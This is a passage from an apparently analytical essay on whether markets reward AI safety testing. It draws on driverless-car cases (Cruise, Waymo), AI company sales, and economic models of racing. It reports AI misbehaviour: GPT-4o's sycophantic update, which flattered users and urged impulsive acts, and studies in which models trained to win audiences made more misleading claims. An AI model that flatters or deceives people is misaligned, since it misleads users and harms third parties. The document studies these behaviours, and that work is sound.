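GM's withdrawal was a penalty from an investor, large enough to end the business. But it came 14 months after the crash, long after regulators had stopped the service that was supposed to repay GM's investment. GM might have given up on such an expensive business even without the crash. An event study can't settle this, because Cruise had no publicly traded shares and GM earned most of its money from ordinary cars.

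It is also unclear what Cruise was punished for. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" caused by how Cruise's leaders dealt with regulators. If that is right, Cruise might have kept its permits with the same software by describing the crash fully on the first morning, and other companies would learn more about candour than about testing. The DMV's finding that the cars were unsafe suggests instead that Cruise was punished for the cars themselves. Outsiders can't easily check that finding, because Cruise's crash rate is unknown.

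### How Waymo measures its safety

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers, which covered 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 per cent lower, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. The rate of crashes involving a serious injury or death was 95 per cent lower.

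Waymo's own researchers produce the comparison. They take Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires from every operator of driverless cars, and count them regardless of fault. For human drivers, they start with police crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where Waymo operates. Police never hear about roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human figure to account for these. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

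The correction for unreported crashes makes Waymo's reduction look larger, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be about 74 per cent lower. The choice of city matters more. The reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix, because the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco while Waymo's is similar in both cities.

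The human drivers in the comparison include drunk, tired and distracted ones, so the figures don't show how Waymo compares with a sober driver who is paying attention. The figures also leave out freeway driving, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Because the figures combine many versions of its software, a recent decline in safety could be hard to see.

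Waymo is subject to some outside checks. Peer-reviewed journals have published its methods, and anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, separately analysed about 50 million driverless miles from between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

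The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's, although the method and period were different. The result for all crashes varied more. Waymo's rate was only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. IIHS also had to take the mileage figures from Waymo. The study, *Rise of the machines*, warns that coding crash descriptions in this way will become unworkable as fleets grow.

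A single crash is weak evidence of how thoroughly a company has tested its cars. According to Luu's notes, the San Francisco accident was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. At the rate Waymo uses for human drivers in its own cities, people would have injured one or two pedestrians over that distance. Cruise's record was therefore compatible with its cars driving better than people, worse, or about as well.

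Waymo's published record probably helps it commercially. When the company announced two recalls in November 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) repeated its statement that its cars greatly reduce injuries, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) repeated the 95 per cent figure. It is harder to tell how many passengers choose Waymo for its record. It is also unclear whether rivals forced Waymo to be careful, since a California State Assembly paper describes it as the only driverless company with a permit to run a full service in the state. Its competitors there are mostly taxis with human drivers.

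### Dangers that never became crashes

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that happens not to hurt anyone, which caused most of Waymo's trouble in 2026. In April its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving the next day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software by the end of June. Freeway service was returning in late July, according to Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

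The fix didn't prevent further incidents. Rivers reports eight more in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In one of the last cases before the ban, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread widely. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that the incidents had continued despite the restrictions and corrective action that followed the May incidents.

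Waymo stopped selling freeway rides in every market that same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It kept testing on freeways outside California with specialists at the wheel and continued its service on city streets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One followed a collision and concerned cars that failed to respond properly to people directing traffic by hand, a problem for which Waymo had already updated the software. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final fix for that problem by the end of the month, so the cars stayed off freeways.

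NHTSA is also asking whether an earlier fix worked. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. A company can therefore respond to a failure, test a fix and still release one that doesn't work.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. Its passengers reached their destinations, and few had reason to switch to another taxi. Construction workers, who were not Waymo's customers, were most at risk, but a regulator could act on the danger before anyone was hurt.

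Waymo's behaviour is harder to interpret. In May it voluntarily restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents. In the autumn it kept the freeway service running through all eleven incidents and stopped it only on the day of the ban. But it then went further than California required, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It may have wanted to protect its reputation or feared similar orders in other states, and what happened to Cruise gave it good reason to worry about both.

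### What chatbots and coding agents lack

California can withdraw a driverless car's permission to operate at any time. A company also needs approval from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, before it can charge fares. The commission approved one Waymo request in August that the company had filed in January (CPUC, 2026). When a failure leads to a delay or suspension that stops sales, the company loses money even if customers don't mind the failure.

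Small fines probably matter much less. California's new rules let police cite driverless cars for traffic violations, but ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman as saying that a ticket for a few hundred dollars means little to a big company. He sees some merit in the argument that keeping count of violations is enough to change the company's behaviour. That argument relies on reputation, but it also requires the state to keep the count.

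American companies that sell chatbots or coding agents face much weaker versions of these rules.

| | Driverless taxi in California | Chatbot or coding agent in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The company needs permits, which the state can suspend | The company can release it without a permit |
| Reports of failures | The company must report crashes that injure someone | Some states require reports, but only of the gravest incidents and only from large developers |
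| Repairs | The company must file a public recall for a safety defect | The company can usually change the system without explaining why |
| Amount of use | Waymo publishes its driverless mileage | Companies seldom publish enough to work out a failure rate |

The last row would be the hardest to copy. Airbag deployments are easy to count and can be compared with the record of human drivers. Nobody has an equally clear definition of a chatbot failure, or a comparable record of how often human advisers make the same mistakes. Some failures of coding agents are easier to count, such as deleting a customer's database. A company could divide these failures by the number of tasks its agents carried out, much as Waymo divides crashes by miles.

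The conduct of driverless car companies suggests that few AI companies would publish their failure rates unless they had to. Federal rules require driverless car companies to report crashes but not the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Cruise, Waymo, Zoox and others filed crash reports, but IIHS found that only Waymo published its driverless mileage. Passengers could have treated the others' silence as a bad sign and pushed them to publish too, but that pressure has not been enough, even in a business where a failure can kill someone.

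## What business customers and consumers reward

Information about testing changes a company's sales only if buyers act on it. The fourth premise is that buyers want the reliability that testing provides. This may be less true of consumers than of businesses. A business usually loses money when its AI is wrong, while a person asking a chatbot for advice may enjoy the wrong answer more than the right one.

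### Anthropic's sales to businesses

Anthropic is the obvious test case, since it sells mostly to businesses and advertises its caution. In December 2025, Kahn reported that its revenue was approaching a rate of $10 billion a year, more than ten times what it earned in 2024. The number of customers on course to spend over $100,000 a year had risen sevenfold. According to figures the companies gave investors that summer, Anthropic's sales of model access to businesses that build their own products were $3.1 billion, compared with $2.9 billion for OpenAI, a much larger company. A survey by Menlo Ventures found that Anthropic had about a third of the business market and OpenAI a quarter, but Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the numbers.

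Some of this probably came from Anthropic's reputation for safety. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. This was especially true of customers in finance and health care, where a leak of private records is expensive. Johnston has a reason to speak well of a business partner, but his account is plausible.

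Many business customers also believe that Claude is harder to talk into revealing company secrets or producing hate speech, either of which would embarrass the business that deployed it. The same resistance to manipulation makes it harder to get instructions for a biological weapon out of Claude, so a bank that pays to avoid embarrassment also pays for some protection against weapons misuse.

Kahn, however, says Claude won business customers largely because it did their work better, above all writing software. The design company Figma chose Claude for a product that turns written instructions into working apps because Claude wrote better code, but kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some of its office software after finding it better with spreadsheets and presentations. Amazon also helped by building Claude into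 the world's largest cloud computing service, where many companies already bought their computing.

Rival models were considerably cheaper, so a low price can't explain the growth. Kahn says most businesses would pay more for even slightly better accuracy on essential tasks, which is good evidence that they value reliability. But he adds that this could change as the gap in performance between models narrows. IBM's chief commercial officer already thought the company's new coding tool would probably have been too expensive if built on Claude alone.

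To measure how much businesses value safety, a researcher would have to offer purchasing managers pairs of equally capable models with different safety records and vary the price until they switched. None of the customers in Kahn's article faced that choice. Their decisions show that businesses pay for accuracy and security, but not how much they would pay to protect people outside the business.

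Users' complaints also suggest that they value reliability. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracked Reddit discussion before and after model releases. Claude 4 had the most favourable reception in the study, but its successor, Claude 4.1, was received badly. Talk of declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points, more than any other topic, and 80 per cent of it was negative. Anthropic had acknowledged a bug that made the model worse for a few days, and one user accused it of not admitting that the problem continued. The other main complaint was a new weekly usage limit. Reddit users are not corporate buyers, but they noticed the fall in reliability within days and criticised Anthropic's apparent lack of candour as well as the fault itself.

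### The ChatGPT update that users liked

Dario Amodei told Kahn that selling to businesses gives Anthropic better incentives than selling to consumers, because consumer companies tend to earn money from advertising and so want their products to be addictive. He was promoting his own business model, but an episode at OpenAI in April 2025 gives his claim some support.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI was updating GPT‑4o, the model behind it, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI trains such updates partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several *reward signals* score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding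 on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this and other changes probably weakened the main signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

Before releasing the new version, OpenAI ran automated tests of its ability and behaviour, and the results looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave a small group of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one. The users seemed to like the update, but some of the expert staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it, and its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' unease and released the update.

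OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

Supporters of market pressure can point out that OpenAI withdrew the update within four days of starting the release, after a public backlash and without an order from a regulator. But the company had already tested the update on users, and released it because they responded well. A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. Perhaps users judge single answers in a test, while flattery becomes obvious only after days of use and when people compare their conversations. If so, the public noticed the flattery in this case because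 it was so crude, and a milder version might have gone unnoticed both in the test and after release.

OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call" and promised to change its testing. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and try some updates on volunteers first. It would also treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for stopping a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. The last promise matters most here, because it commits the company to overruling its customers' preferences. These were only intentions when OpenAI published them, a week after the update came out, and the company was the only judge of whether it kept them.

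### Whether people prefer to be flattered

The GPT-4o ratings were OpenAI's private data. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on the same question with 2,405 people. It first shows that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by the forum's community, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

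In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from that forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live chat, those who talked to the flattering chatbot were also 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions, 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends. Part of that harm falls on the other person in the conflict, who isn't a customer of the chatbot's maker.

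The comparison was harsh, though. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the other chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people may simply have disliked being told off. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included a neutral option. Its 500 participants talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which one to continue with. The 54.6 per cent who picked the flatterer tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The remaining 45 per cent chose the neutral or challenging chatbot, and they are a large market for a company that wants to sell candour.

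Companies also train models on collections of human ratings, which could teach flattery even if nobody intended it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three such collections and found that the answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often came where the user deserved agreement.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found no demand for extra flattery from chatbots. In their study, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants talked to an ordinary chatbot before some decisions, and before others to a version told to make them feel confident in their leaning. About 62 per cent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 per cent for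 the more flattering one. After each chat, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot again, knowing that their answer might count.

Users were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more flattering version again, and found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The difference in demand is small and only weakly significant, but it is evidence against the idea that users always want more praise. Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in flattery since 2024. Flattery should have increased across these models if competition were driving companies to flatter users more.

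These results can be reconciled if people like a certain amount of flattery and companies already supply about that amount. Competition would then hurt a company that goes well above that amount, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, or below it for users' own good. Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with more of it, and all 102 models already gave more supporting than opposing arguments. The experiment included no chatbot less flattering than the ordinary one, so it doesn't show how many users a company would lose by offering one. The topics also differed. People make money by being right about an investment, but they can enjoy being told they were right in a quarrel even if they weren't.

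The ordinary level of flattery may also do less damage than people fear. Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted the opposite. The chatbot flattered people but also told them things they hadn't considered.

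### Training models to win customers

A company can also train a model to win over its client's customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how this affects honesty. They had two small, freely available models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning versions. Their second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

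They compared each trained model with its original on new products, candidates and stories, and had a third model look for false or misleading statements. These are the results for the second method:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
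| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Llama's social media posts were the exception and became more accurate.

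The increases look larger in the paper's summary because it reports them as percentages of small numbers. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent rise in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 points increased deception by 5.7 per cent, and the method that increased deception by 14 per cent raised sales by 5.9 points. It is also unclear whether the deception won customers, since Qwen's pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better. When El and Zou showed real people pairs of Llama's pitches, participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, but that version may have been better written as well as less honest.

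The simulated shoppers also never received their goods. A real buyer who finds that the watch case is plastic can return it and leave a bad review, which hurts the seller's reputation. El and Zou's experiment leaves this out, so it best describes markets where buyers approve before they learn the truth, or never learn it. Advice on a quarrel fits that description better than a watch does.

### Customers who left ChatGPT

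Consumers punished OpenAI in early 2026 for making a deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and it lost its contract on 27 February. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The work was worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

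Users reacted immediately. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. Nearly four times as many Americans deleted ChatGPT from their phones on 28 February as on the day before. Over the first four days, deletions averaged three times the previous month's rate. Claude's American downloads rose by 37 per cent on the Friday and another 51 per cent on the Saturday, and on 2 March they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28 per cent on the Friday and 25 per cent on the Saturday, so some of the new users were paying.

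Lee gives growth rates but not the number of people involved, which makes the boycott look bigger than it probably was. If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on a normal day, tripling that rate for four days means an extra eight deletions per 1,000 users. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday, but after the weekend's losses they were only 2 per cent below the previous week's level. Visits to its website fell more, by 17 per cent over the week. Its daily users worldwide rose by 3 per cent on the Monday.

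ChatGPT had about 60 times as many users on phones as Claude. If 1 per cent of them had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60 per cent. A boycott of this size therefore barely hurts the market leader but greatly benefits a small rival with a better reputation.

It is unclear how long the effect lasted. ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users fell from over 50 per cent at the start of the year to 46.4 per cent on 31 May, according to Sensor Tower figures cited in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026). But *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) notes that ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users and that people were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute. A campaign called QuitGPT was still urging people to delete the app in June (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth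 movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*).

According to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), the campaign said that month that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel. Even if all of them did, that would be 0.07 per cent of a billion users. By then the campaign's complaints included a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting President Trump, so some of those leaving objected to the company's politics.

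Surveillance and autonomous weapons mostly threaten people other than the user, so the boycott shows that consumers sometimes act on harm to others. The case was easy to judge because it involved two named companies, a public refusal and a free alternative. Consumers were also responding more to the refusal than to a difference in safeguards, because Axios reports that the Pentagon had agreed to limits for OpenAI similar to those Anthropic wanted. They could take part without reading a test report, and the boycott didn't reward any company for testing its models more.

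### What a customer will pay for

A purely self-interested customer will pay for a safety property up to the amount it saves the customer. Suppose an insurer uses an AI model to write a million letters a year, and a supplier offers a better-tested version with stronger safeguards.

| Effect of the better-tested version | Value to the insurer per year |
|---|---|
| Wrong letters fall from 2% to 1%, and each costs $5 to put right | +$50,000 |
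| The chance of a $20 million leak of customers' records falls from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 | +$20,000 |
| Criminals find it harder to use the same model to attack a hospital | $0 |
| Safeguards against criminals wrongly block 0.5% of letters, which staff then write by hand for $5 each | −$25,000 |

The insurer would pay up to $45,000 more for this version, and up to $70,000 for one with the same accuracy and security but no safeguards against criminals. A rival that drops those safeguards can therefore charge more or win the contract, although the hospital is worse off. Testing can narrow the gap. A supplier that finds out which harmless letters its safeguards block can fix the safeguards, so it has a commercial reason to test them.

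Real customers have put the same kind of pressure on Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use Claude. Business customers pressed for the Mythos models that Anthropic had held back. Daniela Amodei, quoted in McDowell, paraphrased them as saying they believed in cyber defence "but I really want access to that model". Consumers who prefer a flattering chatbot are also avoiding a safety property, though the advice they turn down would partly have protected them.

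The zero in the table is the entry most likely to change. If the press named the insurer as a customer of the company whose model helped to attack the hospital, some policyholders might leave, and the insurer would start to care which safeguards its supplier used. The Pentagon dispute had that effect on some ChatGPT users for at least a few days. But most misuse of AI never gets such attention, and an insurer that doesn't expect a scandal has no reason to pay for protection against one.

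## Whether more rivals mean more testing or less

An insurer can leave a careless AI supplier only if it has others to choose from. But those rivals also limit what a careful supplier can charge, and they may release their models first. The fifth premise is that rivalry rewards care more than speed. Economists have modelled rivalry in several ways and disagree about whether an extra rival makes companies more careful.

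### Somewhere to go, and less to lose

In *Reputation and Competition* (2002), the economist Johannes Hörner argues that rivals keep firms working hard. In his model, customers see a firm's results but not its effort. If a firm has satisfied them for years, they could blame one failure on bad luck and stay, so the firm could relax. But when rivals have a clean record, disappointed customers leave at once, so every firm has to keep trying. Even a careful firm loses its customers after one unlucky failure.

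Kranton's *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (2003) examines how rivals affect price. Klein and Leffler's model assumes that firms don't compete for market share. In Kranton's model, a firm can win its rivals' customers by charging a lower price, as long as those customers still believe the firm will find it profitable to deliver high quality.

Shapiro's example shows how price competition can destroy the quality premium. A firm that spends 10 on the good version has to charge 10.4 to stay honest. It stays honest because it expects to earn the extra 0.4 in each future year. Today's price doesn't affect that incentive, because the firm receives it whether or not it cheats. A firm can therefore sell at 10 today to attract customers, who can still trust it if they expect the price to return to 10.4. But if every firm does this every year, the price never returns to 10.4,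 buyers stop expecting a premium, and no firm has a reason to be honest.

A hypothetical example combines the two effects. As in the earlier one, skipping some tests saves a company $10 million, buyers have an 80 per cent chance of finding out, and the interest rate is 10 per cent.

| Suppliers in the market | Company's yearly profit from customers who trust it | Share of them who leave if they find out | Expected loss from skipping the tests |
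|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | 10% | $4 million |
| 2 | $3 million | 60% | $14.4 million |
| 10 | $0.5 million | 95% | $3.8 million |

The company runs the tests only when it has a single rival. A monopolist skips them because its customers can hardly leave, and a company with nine rivals skips them because it earns too little from its customers to mind losing them. If real markets follow this pattern, the handful of companies that build the most advanced models may have a stronger incentive to test than the many companies that sell products based on them.

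### Deployers that share a provider

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one provider supplies an AI model to *m* competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency can make such accidents rarer by collecting safety data and training the model on it. The data can come, for instance, from people who attack the chatbot to find its faults.

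With *n* units of safety data, each sale costs a deployer

*a + b/n^β*.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the avoidable accident costs, and *β* measures how fast more data reduces them. If *β* is 1, doubling the data halves these costs. A deployer wants an amount of data proportional to *A^(1/(1 + β))*, where *A* is how strongly its profit responds to its cost per sale.

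Tsoy compares this with the amount that would maximise the industry's joint profit, if the companies agreed on safety spending but still competed for sales. Under competition, *A* is larger by a factor of

*(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)*,

where *γ* measures how similar the products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. The table uses *γ = 0.8* and *β = 1*, and sets the amount of data that each of two competing deployers chooses at 100.

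| Deployers | Safety data each one chooses | Amount that maximises joint profit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 92 | 60 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 80 | 42 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 62 | 24 | 2.65 |

Competing deployers spend more on safety than they would if they planned together, and the gap widens with each additional rival. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking customers from the others. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole gains nothing when they move.

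Yet each deployer spends less on safety data as the number of rivals grows. It makes fewer sales, but the data costs the same whether it improves a million bookings or a hundred thousand. With five deployers in the market, each collects 20 per cent less data than it would with two, which makes the accident cost of each sale about 25 per cent higher.

Tsoy's formula covers two or more deployers. With the same demand and costs, a single deployer would collect about 8 per cent more data than each of two. This seems to contradict even the weaker version of the claim, but Tsoy keeps the cost of an accident fixed however many rivals there are, whereas the claim is that an accident costs a company more when its customers can easily switch. Avoidable accident costs would need to be about 18 per cent higher with two deployers than with one to cancel the difference, and another 57 per cent higher with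 five. Such increases seem possible, but nobody has measured them.

It is also hard to say whether the deployers collect enough data. Tsoy's measure of market welfare adds consumers' gains from trade to the industry's profits. By that standard, deployers in this example collect 6 per cent too little data when there are two of them and 9 per cent too much when there are five. But the measure leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers, so even five deployers may collect too little.

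The provider's safety work improves every deployer's product at once, but the provider earns money from that work only through access fees, which each deployer negotiates separately. Suppose the provider charges by subscription, captures half of the gain, and has to quadruple its data to double the benefit to deployers. If deployers also collect their own data, the provider does about a quarter of the safety work that would maximise joint profit. The deployers make up the difference, but at greater expense. They would collectively be willing to pay the provider to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce that deal.

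In the main model, the provider suffers no loss of reputation when a deployer's chatbot fails. This hardly fits OpenAI or Anthropic, whose names appear in the news when their AI systems misbehave. The model also has only one provider, so it doesn't cover competition between the companies that build AI systems. Tsoy considers only non-catastrophic errors that more data can reduce. Safety work in the model costs money but never delays a release.

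### What a company gains by being first

Delay matters if the first company to release keeps an advantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe several ways this could happen. Users' questions and corrections help improve a model, and a better model helps its developer write the code for the next one. An assistant that has learned a customer's habits is also awkward to replace. But they cite research suggesting that the advantage from data is weaker when rivals can get similar data or when additional data stops helping.

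The evidence so far is mixed on whether releasing early helps a company. OpenAI released its chatbot first and kept a far larger consumer audience than Anthropic, yet Anthropic caught up with it in selling model access to businesses. Businesses compare models on their own work and often use several at once, so being early may matter less to them. But these are only two companies, and they differ in many other ways.

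Choi and colleagues give a company two periods. It can release a new AI product at once, or spend the first period testing it and then decide. A safe product earns the company 1 in each period and gives consumers a further benefit of *C*. An unsafe one causes harm *D* when released, of which the company pays *L*, and the company then withdraws it. A company without rivals makes the choice that is best for society if

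*L = D/(1 + C)*.

Suppose *C* is 3 and *D* is 40. The company receives a quarter of the total benefit, so it should pay a quarter of the harm, which is 10. With only one period and no chance to test, it would then release the product if the chance of harm was below 1 in 11, which is also the best limit for society. If it paid only 4, it would accept a chance of up to 1 in 5. This changes what the second premise requires, because a company that paid for all the harm but received only part of the benefit would be too cautious.

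Even without competition, a company may have no reason to use a weak test. If the two periods count equally, it ignores any test that would catch fewer than half of unsafe products. Instead, it either releases the product immediately and learns from what happens, or never releases it. This result assumes that withdrawing a product ends the harm, which is doubtful for a model that anyone can download and keep.

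Now add a rival whose product is so similar that both are safe or both are unsafe. Suppose a safe product earns $100 million in each period for the company or companies selling it, an unsafe one costs them $1 billion, and the chance that the products are unsafe is 10 per cent. Testing reveals the answer with certainty. A company that releases alone in the first period keeps 70 per cent of the market in the second. These are one company's expected profits:

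| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests first | $45 million | $27 million |
| Company releases now | $53 million | $40 million |

Each company does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both skip the tests. Each then expects to earn $5 million less than if both had waited. This race to the bottom depends on the first-mover advantage. If an early release brought no lasting gain in market share, both companies would test.

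When the early company would keep between about 56 and 61 per cent of the market, either outcome is possible. Each company tests if it expects the other to test, and releases if it expects the other to release. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. A public promise to test could be enough to prevent the race if the rival believed it.

Rivalry can also make companies too slow to release. When tests are poor and the products are similar, everyone learns from the first release whether the technology is safe, so each company would rather let another take that risk. Fewer companies then release early than would maximise their joint profit. In the general model, companies release too early when the chance of harm is fairly low and too late when it is higher. When it is higher still, no company releases early, with or without competition. Companies are more likely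 to race when their technologies are more similar, which matters because so many AI products rely on a few underlying models.

### Races with one winner

In *AI Safety and Competition*, the slower company still gets some customers. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, consider an AI so powerful that each team badly wants to be first. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, describe the version of this model in which teams know each other's abilities. A team's score is its ability minus the safety work it does, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety work, between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing. *Enmity*, *e*, measures how bad a team considers losing. At 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as the disaster.

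Suppose the most able team is ahead by *Δ*. The second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety work to more than *Δ* below the leader's. The leader does as much safety work as it can without tempting the second team to try, which is *Δ/e*, where *e* is enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader does 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. The second team could win by cutting its safety work to just under 0.3. But it values a safe defeat half as much as a safe victory, so a 30 per cent chance of winning safely is worth no more to it than a 60 per cent chance of losing safely.

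Extra teams increase the danger because they reduce the leader's likely lead. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with five. Reducing the difference between winning and losing reduces the danger. Bova and colleagues suggest that teams promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits. If the winner gave half to causes that every team valued as highly as its own success, this would in effect halve enmity. In the example with a lead of 0.3, that would remove the danger.

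Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make a race more dangerous. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of intellectual work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed.

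In a market above a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris's account of the paper (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result with a different method and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region".

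### Why the models disagree

Polborn, one of the three economists behind the AGI model, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) argues that adding a second developer creates the danger and adding more reduces it. In one example, where winning is worth a tenth as much as survival and a small technical lead is often decisive, the chance of catastrophe is 42 per cent with two developers, 32 per cent with five and 21 per cent with ten.

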